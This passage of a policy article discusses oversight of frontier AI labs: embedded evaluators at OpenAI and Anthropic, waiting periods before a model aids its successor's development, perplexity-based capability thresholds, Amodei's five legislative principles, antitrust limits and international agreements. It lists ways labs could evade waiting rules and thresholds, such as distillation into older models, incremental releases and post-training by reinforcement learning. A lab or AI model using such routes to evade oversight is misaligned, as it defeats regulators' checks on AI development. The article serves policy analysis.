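| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It has six weeks, and can't tell the public its results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes all four projects but denies that they keep Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

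Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agreed that the company was backing away from its promise. They have a grievance, since OpenAI reportedly dismissed them for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, but anyone can check their claim by comparing the published terms with the promise. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more.

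The pilots may lead to better checks. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight weeks of follow-up work early next year, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. For now, METR might have enough access to Anthropic to tell the public if the company broke a promise to slow down, but nobody has comparable access at OpenAI.

### Waiting periods

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares a waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14-day rule, to a control rod that slows a nuclear chain reaction. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes him suggesting that a qualified agency could substantially extend the 60-to-90-day period he wants in law.

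An embedded evaluator could check much of this from computer records, since a lab's systems can log which staff used which model, when, and for what project. Anthropic decides for itself when its 14 days begin and which models count, but under a law an agency would presumably decide.

How much the rule slows a lab depends on how often it finishes a new model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. That is roughly one every five or six weeks. If each counted as advancing the frontier, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research about a third of the time. A 75-day wait would last longer than the gap between models, so researchers would always be working with a model about two generations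 old.

The difficulty is that a lab could get around the rule in several ways.

- **Safety work.** Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, but the same work can improve both safety and capability. A model that cleans up training data to make its successor better behaved may also make it more capable.
- **Small steps.** A lab could train a series of models that each improve only slightly on the last, and claim that none of them advances the frontier. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait.
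- **Copying.** The new model could write answers that the lab uses to train an older model, which would then do the research. The rule has to cover what a model produces as well as the model itself.
- **An early start.** Models go through several stages of training, and staff can use an unfinished version. If the clock starts only when training ends, the lab could do some of the forbidden research beforehand.

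An evaluator with access to the logs would have a good chance of noticing most of these, though separating safety work from capability work would still require judgement. The simplest solution is for the lab to record each exempt use and for the evaluator to publish the total. Readers could then judge whether, for example, it was plausible that half of the new model's research time had gone to safety.

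### Capability thresholds and perplexity

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which new restrictions begin. Rival labs could abide by a common threshold only if they all measured ability in the same way. Perplexity is one candidate for a shared measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better predictions. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Suppose the four words that actually come next had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/256, and the fourth root of that, their geometric mean, is 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by this mean, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

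Perplexity has several advantages as a shared measure. It tends to fall steadily as developers use more data and computing power in pretraining, and they can roughly estimate from small experiments what a large run will achieve. A regulator could therefore apply a threshold before the run begins. An evaluator can also measure perplexity on any text, including text written last week that no model has seen, so a lab can't train for the test. Ordinary AI exams lose their value once models get nearly everything right, but perplexity is less prone to this problem.

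Labs would have to measure models' uncertainty in the same units. Models read text in chunks called tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Two models might predict each character equally well, with one bit of uncertainty per character. If one model's tokens are four characters long and the other's are five, their perplexities per token would be 2⁴ and 2⁵, or 16 and 32. Measuring uncertainty per character removes this difference.

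The more serious problem is that perplexity is a poor measure of what a model gains in later training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and can even make those predictions worse. A lab could stop just short of the threshold in pretraining and then use reinforcement learning to build a far more capable agent. Perplexity could help to limit pretraining, but lawmakers would need other tests for later training.

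OpenAI has published data on how its models' perplexity has changed over time, which thezvi calls an excellent sign. Such data would be more useful if other labs published it too and an outsider ran the tests, because a lab that wanted to look slow could report its results selectively.

OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limiting superintelligence relative to people, which poses a harder measurement problem. The limit couldn't be enforced without a measure of capability and a threshold. Perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, wouldn't work as the measure, because language models have been better than people at predicting the next word for years while remaining worse at many other things. A regulator would have to choose which people and which work to use, then compare models with those people on the same work. This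 gets even harder above human level, because the people writing the tests may not be able to tell a good answer from a better one.

### The accord and the five principles

On 29 September, two months before Amodei's second essay, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies pledged, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

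The accord requires so little that thezvi thinks OpenAI's November agreements plausibly satisfy it, even though they fall well short of what Altman had promised 17 days before signing it. The accord may still get auditors into companies that would otherwise have refused them, but a company can meet its terms while developing AI as fast as it likes.

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes five principles for a law. Common Dreams summarises them.

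1. A company would have to assess the risks before it trains an advanced model or uses it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any it considered unsafe.
3. Embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's.
4. A powerful new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it could help to build its successors.
5. A company would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before it advanced its models further.

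The last of these could stop training before it starts, which goes much further than blocking a finished product. Compliance would also be fairly easy to check in the case of the largest pretraining runs, which occupy huge numbers of chips for weeks or months. Many employees and suppliers would know about a secret run of that size. Reinforcement learning and small experiments would be easier to hide.

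The harder question is who decides whether a safety threshold has been met. thezvi supports independent audits of risk assessments, but thinks xAI or Meta could probably game any required report if they chose to. He also says that the major labs already test their models, and that a test matters only if failing it has consequences. The government can impose a consequence by blocking a model, provided that officials are competent and willing to use that power.

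Brivael Le Pogam, the AI entrepreneur who called the plan an attempt to shut out newcomers, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An official might block or approve a company's model depending on whether the company had annoyed the president. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan are a partial safeguard. If they could publish their findings, a regulator would find it harder to ignore a dangerous model or invent a reason to stop a safe one.

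### Agreements between competitors

American labs could slow down sooner by agreeing among themselves than by waiting for Congress. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to develop products more slowly looks much the same. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

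A safety motive may not protect labs from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society. It refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs that agreed to limit their pace of development would be making a similar argument. Agreements on how to test a model are legally safer, since competitors often set technical standards together.

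Each lab can still slow down by itself, and labs can jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all. Congress could also exempt a narrowly written safety agreement from antitrust law. The head of the Federal Trade Commission has made clear that he would be suspicious of such an agreement, so lawyers at any of these companies would probably want a written exemption.

Evaluators could provide some of the reassurance that rivals can't legally give each other. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. With enough access, it could report publicly whether each lab was keeping its own promises, without the labs having to discuss their plans with each other. It would have to avoid passing on private schedules, because that could look like collusion.

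### The president and Congress

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Trump has dismissed calls to regulate AI and that Republicans in Congress have mostly followed him. Democrats take over both houses in January, and their leaders want a bill that addresses voters' worries about AI.

Democrats' majorities are not large enough to pass a bill against the president's wishes. With 56 senators, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each house to override him. That would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming everyone voted and every Democrat supported the bill.

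A compromise is more likely than an override, and the signing of the accord shows that Trump will accept some outside checks if they are voluntary. He might also sign a weak law, or one attached to a spending bill he needs. But the agency that grants waivers and extends waiting periods would probably be part of his administration. If the law left everything to that agency's discretion, it could have little effect until he leaves office, so the law should set a minimum wait that the agency can lengthen but not shorten.

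US states can act on their own unless Congress stops them. A large state could require labs that do business there to admit evaluators or report when they start a major training run, but it would struggle to negotiate with China.

### Whether America can start alone

Amodei thinks America can take reasonable precautions because its labs are ahead, and he wants Congress to protect that lead by passing three bills that would tighten control of advanced chips. Eli Lifland and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the lead is too short and want an international deal.

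The two sides disagree less about the next step than about how much it will achieve. Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90 day wait would cause a delay of about two months. That is shorter than even a six-month lead over China, so fear of China is a poor reason to reject the wait. thezvi thinks the lead is more useful than Amodei suggests, because a country that catches up by following others may not be able to advance much further on its own.

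To get the extra year or two he wants, Amodei would need either a larger lead or China's cooperation, and he can't count on having either in time. An international deal would also be harder to check, because neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors the access an employee has to its best labs, which may do military work. The institute's draft agreement relies instead on tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them. That could work for large data centres, which are hard to hide and need a lot of electricity. It would be much less effective against a small team that found a better training method, although the draft would ban such research too.

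In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't require either country to slow down or reveal what it is building. If American labs spent a year under inspection first, negotiators would have some tested methods to offer China, and the American government could no longer be accused of asking for restraint it didn't practise.

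### A wait that outsiders can confirm

A longer waiting period, checked by embedded evaluators, would do the most to make a call to slow down believable. Using AI to build better AI is central to Anthropic's business plan, so a long wait would require the company to give up something it values. That would be harder for an insincere lab to fake than an essay or a test report. A lab can also start without asking its rivals, which avoids problems with competition law, and without waiting for Trump or China.

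Evaluators alone would make a lab more honest about its speed but would not slow it down. METR watched Anthropic for eleven weeks and found it was accelerating. Capability thresholds may eventually matter more than waiting periods, but they need measures that nobody has yet agreed on. A law would probably improve safety more because it would also bind reluctant labs, but people could infer little about a lab's sincerity from its compliance.

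Fourteen days is too short to be strong evidence of Anthropic's commitment, especially since the company might want a couple of weeks to test a new model anyway. It could adopt the 60 days it asks Congress to impose on everyone, perhaps for a single model at first. That would be a sacrifice if OpenAI and Google didn't follow, and Anthropic might reasonably refuse to repeat it.

METR could immediately start publishing, for each new model, the date when training ended, the date when staff first used the model for capability research, and how much they used it before then under the safety exemption. None of this would reveal to a rival how to build anything. Anthropic has already let METR publish roughly when three unreleased models finished training, so it would be hard to argue that such dates are too secret to share.
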